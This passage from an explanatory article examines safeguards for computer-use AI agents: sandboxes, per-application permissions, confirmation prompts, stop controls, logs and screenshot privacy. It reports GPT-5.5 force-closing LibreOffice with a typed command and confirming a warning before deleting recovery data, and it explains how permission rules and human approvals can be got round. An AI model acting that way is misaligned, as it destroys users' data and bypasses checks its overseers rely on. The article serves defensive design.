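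Isolation protects only the files and programs outside the sandbox, and an agent with internet access can still affect online services. A container would not have stopped the secret key from reaching GitLab, and an agent in a virtual machine can still make real payments. A separate account with limited access helps more in these cases. For example, an expense agent with its own login could be allowed to draft claims but not submit them, leaving that step to the employee.

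Consumer products often give up this isolation because their selling point is that the agent can use the applications already on the user's computer. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, is an example. Anthropic runs Cowork's code and commands in an isolated environment on its own servers, but Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* quotes Anthropic as saying that screen control runs on the user's real desktop, outside the virtual machine Cowork normally uses. Anthropic's *Use Cowork safely* says that Claude clicks and types "without the permission checks that gate other Cowork tools".

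### Permission for each application

On a real desktop, the main limit on an agent is usually which applications it may use. GitHub (2026), the software-hosting company, released computer use for its Copilot assistant as a public preview on 1 October. Copilot asks the user for permission before it controls an application. The user can choose to always allow that application and can withdraw the permission later. OpenAI's Codex has a similar permission system.

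The table compares some of the documented controls. The Google row describes its 2025 specialised model, which developers built into their own products.

| Product | Before the agent starts | While it works |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code | The user enables computer use for each project and grants two macOS permissions | Pressing Esc stops the current action |
| OpenAI's Codex | The user approves each application, once or permanently | Codex may ask again before sensitive or disruptive actions |
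| GitHub Copilot | The user turns the feature on and approves each application, and an organisation can disable it | A typed command turns the feature off |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | The developer supplies the harness and its limits | The model can request confirmation of an action, such as a purchase |

Anthropic requires two macOS permissions: Accessibility, which lets Claude click and type, and Screen Recording, which lets it see the screen. Both are broad, so finer limits have to come from the product.

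Granting permission by application is also rather crude. Access to an email program covers both reading and sending messages, and access to a browser may cover both a recipe site and a bank. Applications can open one another, too. In Anthropic's example, Claude clicks a link in an email program, and the link may open in Chrome even if the user never granted access to Chrome. Anthropic can stop Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening.

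Screen permissions may not cover typed commands. In Codex, file edits and typed commands follow a separate set of approval rules. GPT-5.5 closed LibreOffice with a typed command, so a rule about which windows it could click in would not have prevented this.

GitHub tells users "You remain in control" in its announcement, but includes no test there of how often users notice and stop a mistake. The developer guides from Anthropic and OpenAI explain how to add safeguards but include no measurements of how well they work.

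### Confirmation before lasting changes

Requiring the user's confirmation before a payment or deletion is more precise than having them approve a whole application, but the harness has to detect those actions first. Detection is easy when the model calls a tool named "delete file". It is harder with a left click at [900, 510], which could land on Submit, Discard or blank space, because the coordinates don't show which. The harness has to look up the control in the DOM or accessibility tree, or rely on a model to identify the action as risky.

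Application warnings don't fill this gap, because the agent can respond to them itself. When LibreOffice showed a confirmation prompt before deleting the recovery data, GPT-5.5 confirmed the deletion. Such prompts protect users only if the harness forwards them to those users.

A confirmation request must also state the problem. The user had already asked for the upload, so "Upload this project to GitLab?" would have done little to protect the secret key. "Upload 11 files, including one that contains a secret key?" would have given her a reason to refuse, but the agent or the harness would have to scan the files before asking it.

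In the OpenAI tests mentioned in the previous section, GPT-6 Astra caused fewer unwanted outcomes without the confirmation policy than GPT-5.6 Sol did with it. The model's better judgement appears to have reduced accidental harm more than confirmation did. However, these are the company's own results, and they don't show how carefully employees read confirmation requests after seeing many in one day.

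### Previews, stopping and undo

A preview lets the user check the work before it takes effect. OpenAI offers developers a sample program that fills in a fictional reservation, asks for approval before submitting it, and then checks what the site saved. The user can watch the browser, take over, hand control back or stop the run. For the taxi claim, a useful preview would show the amount, date, category and which receipt is attached. It might also display the receipt, since a wrong amount can look reasonable when the user has nothing to compare it with.

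Claude Code displays a notice when Claude begins using the computer. A user at the keyboard can then press Esc to stop the current action and regain control. Pressing Esc doesn't reverse earlier actions, so it's of limited use after a quick, irreversible one, such as sending an email.

Products increasingly let agents work while the user is away from the computer. OpenAI describes an optional Codex setting that lets the agent operate desktop applications after a Mac has locked. Pluto Security describes a Cowork feature for sending tasks to a desktop from a phone. In both cases, the user may learn of a mistake long after they could have stopped it by pressing Esc.

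An automatic limit works even when no one is watching. OpenAI's sample desktop program stops after 20 model responses, and Anthropic's sample loop stops after ten rounds unless the developer changes the setting. Either limit would have ended the slide task well before GPT-5.5 first forced LibreOffice to close, at step 86. But GPT-5.5 averaged 95 steps per task on *OSWORLD 2.0*, so a limit that low would also have prevented most of the useful work. Limits on particular actions, such as the number of emails sent or the amount spent, seem more practical for long jobs.

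Logs help people see afterwards what the model did. Anthropic advises developers to record every action and its result, and to review the logs. A bare list of clicks is hard to interpret, so a useful log probably needs screenshots too.

Computer-use agents have no general undo command. The user has to rely on whatever each application provides, and some actions can't really be undone. If someone has already copied a leaked key, for example, deleting the file that contained it doesn't help, and the owner has to cancel the key. Undo works best when the developer plans for it, by saving a snapshot of the virtual machine or having the agent edit a copy of a document, though neither method can recall an email.

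### How often to ask

Frequent requests for approval can make a task slower than doing it by hand. The travel claim in *OSWORLD 2.0* took 493 steps. If the employee spent five seconds approving each one, she would spend about 41 minutes on approvals, and she would probably stop reading the requests long before the end.

Suppose an agent asks the user 100 questions, one of which concerns a harmful action. A user who closely reads one question in ten has only about a 10% chance of catching it. If the agent asks five questions and she reads them all, she will see the harmful action if it is among the five. Asking fewer questions is therefore better only if the harness chooses them well.

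The "always allow" option in Copilot and Codex reduces the number of approval requests, but users choose it before they know what later tasks will involve. For example, a user who permanently approves a browser to look up train times has also approved its use when she is signed in to her bank. The most permissive settings remove approval requests altogether. GitHub warns that one such option in its command-line tool gives Copilot the same access to files as the user and lets it run any command she could run, without her approval.

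A reasonable compromise is for the agent to ask only about the actions that are hardest to reverse. Isolation makes this easier. An agent working on a copy of a spreadsheet can make hundreds of changes without asking, and the user can review them together before replacing the original. The agent then asks fewer questions, mostly about payments, messages and uploads, which the user has more reason to read carefully.

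### What else is in the picture

Any screenshot can include information unrelated to the task. In the travel claim, the agent had to view the transactions in a bank account and filter them for travel charges. Before it applied the filter, the screen may well have shown the employee's rent or medical bills. Over a long task, the harness may send hundreds of screenshots to the model's provider.

heise online's *Claude's Computer Use is coming to Cowork and Code* reports that Claude can use anything visible on the screen. Claude Code evidently hides some applications while it works, because it restores them when the user presses Esc. This reduces what a screenshot captures, but it doesn't remove private details from the window Claude is using. OpenAI says that Codex can also access the clipboard in the target application, and a clipboard might contain a password the user copied earlier.

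Who stores the screenshots depends on how the tool is set up. When a developer uses Anthropic's computer tool, the developer's system stores them, and Anthropic processes them to answer each request and applies its retention rules to those requests. OpenAI's examples switch off its ordinary storage of responses, but the company warns that this doesn't end every form of retention. If a third company hosts the browser or desktop, its data policy also applies, so an employee filing an expense claim may be trusting three organisations with the data.

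Passwords need particular care. Anthropic's guide describes putting a username and password in the model's instructions when it needs to log in. A person could instead take over to sign in and then hand control back. This keeps the password out of the instructions, but the agent can still use the account afterwards.

Anthropic tells developers to explain the risks to users and obtain their consent. Other people whose information appears on the screen, such as a colleague who has emailed the user about an illness, normally have no chance to agree or object. Closing unrelated windows, turning off notifications and using a separate browser profile would keep much of this information out of the screenshots. For its own desktop products, Anthropic also recommends against computer use in applications with sensitive health, financial or other personal records. Following that advice strictly would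 rule out opening the bank account for the travel claim.
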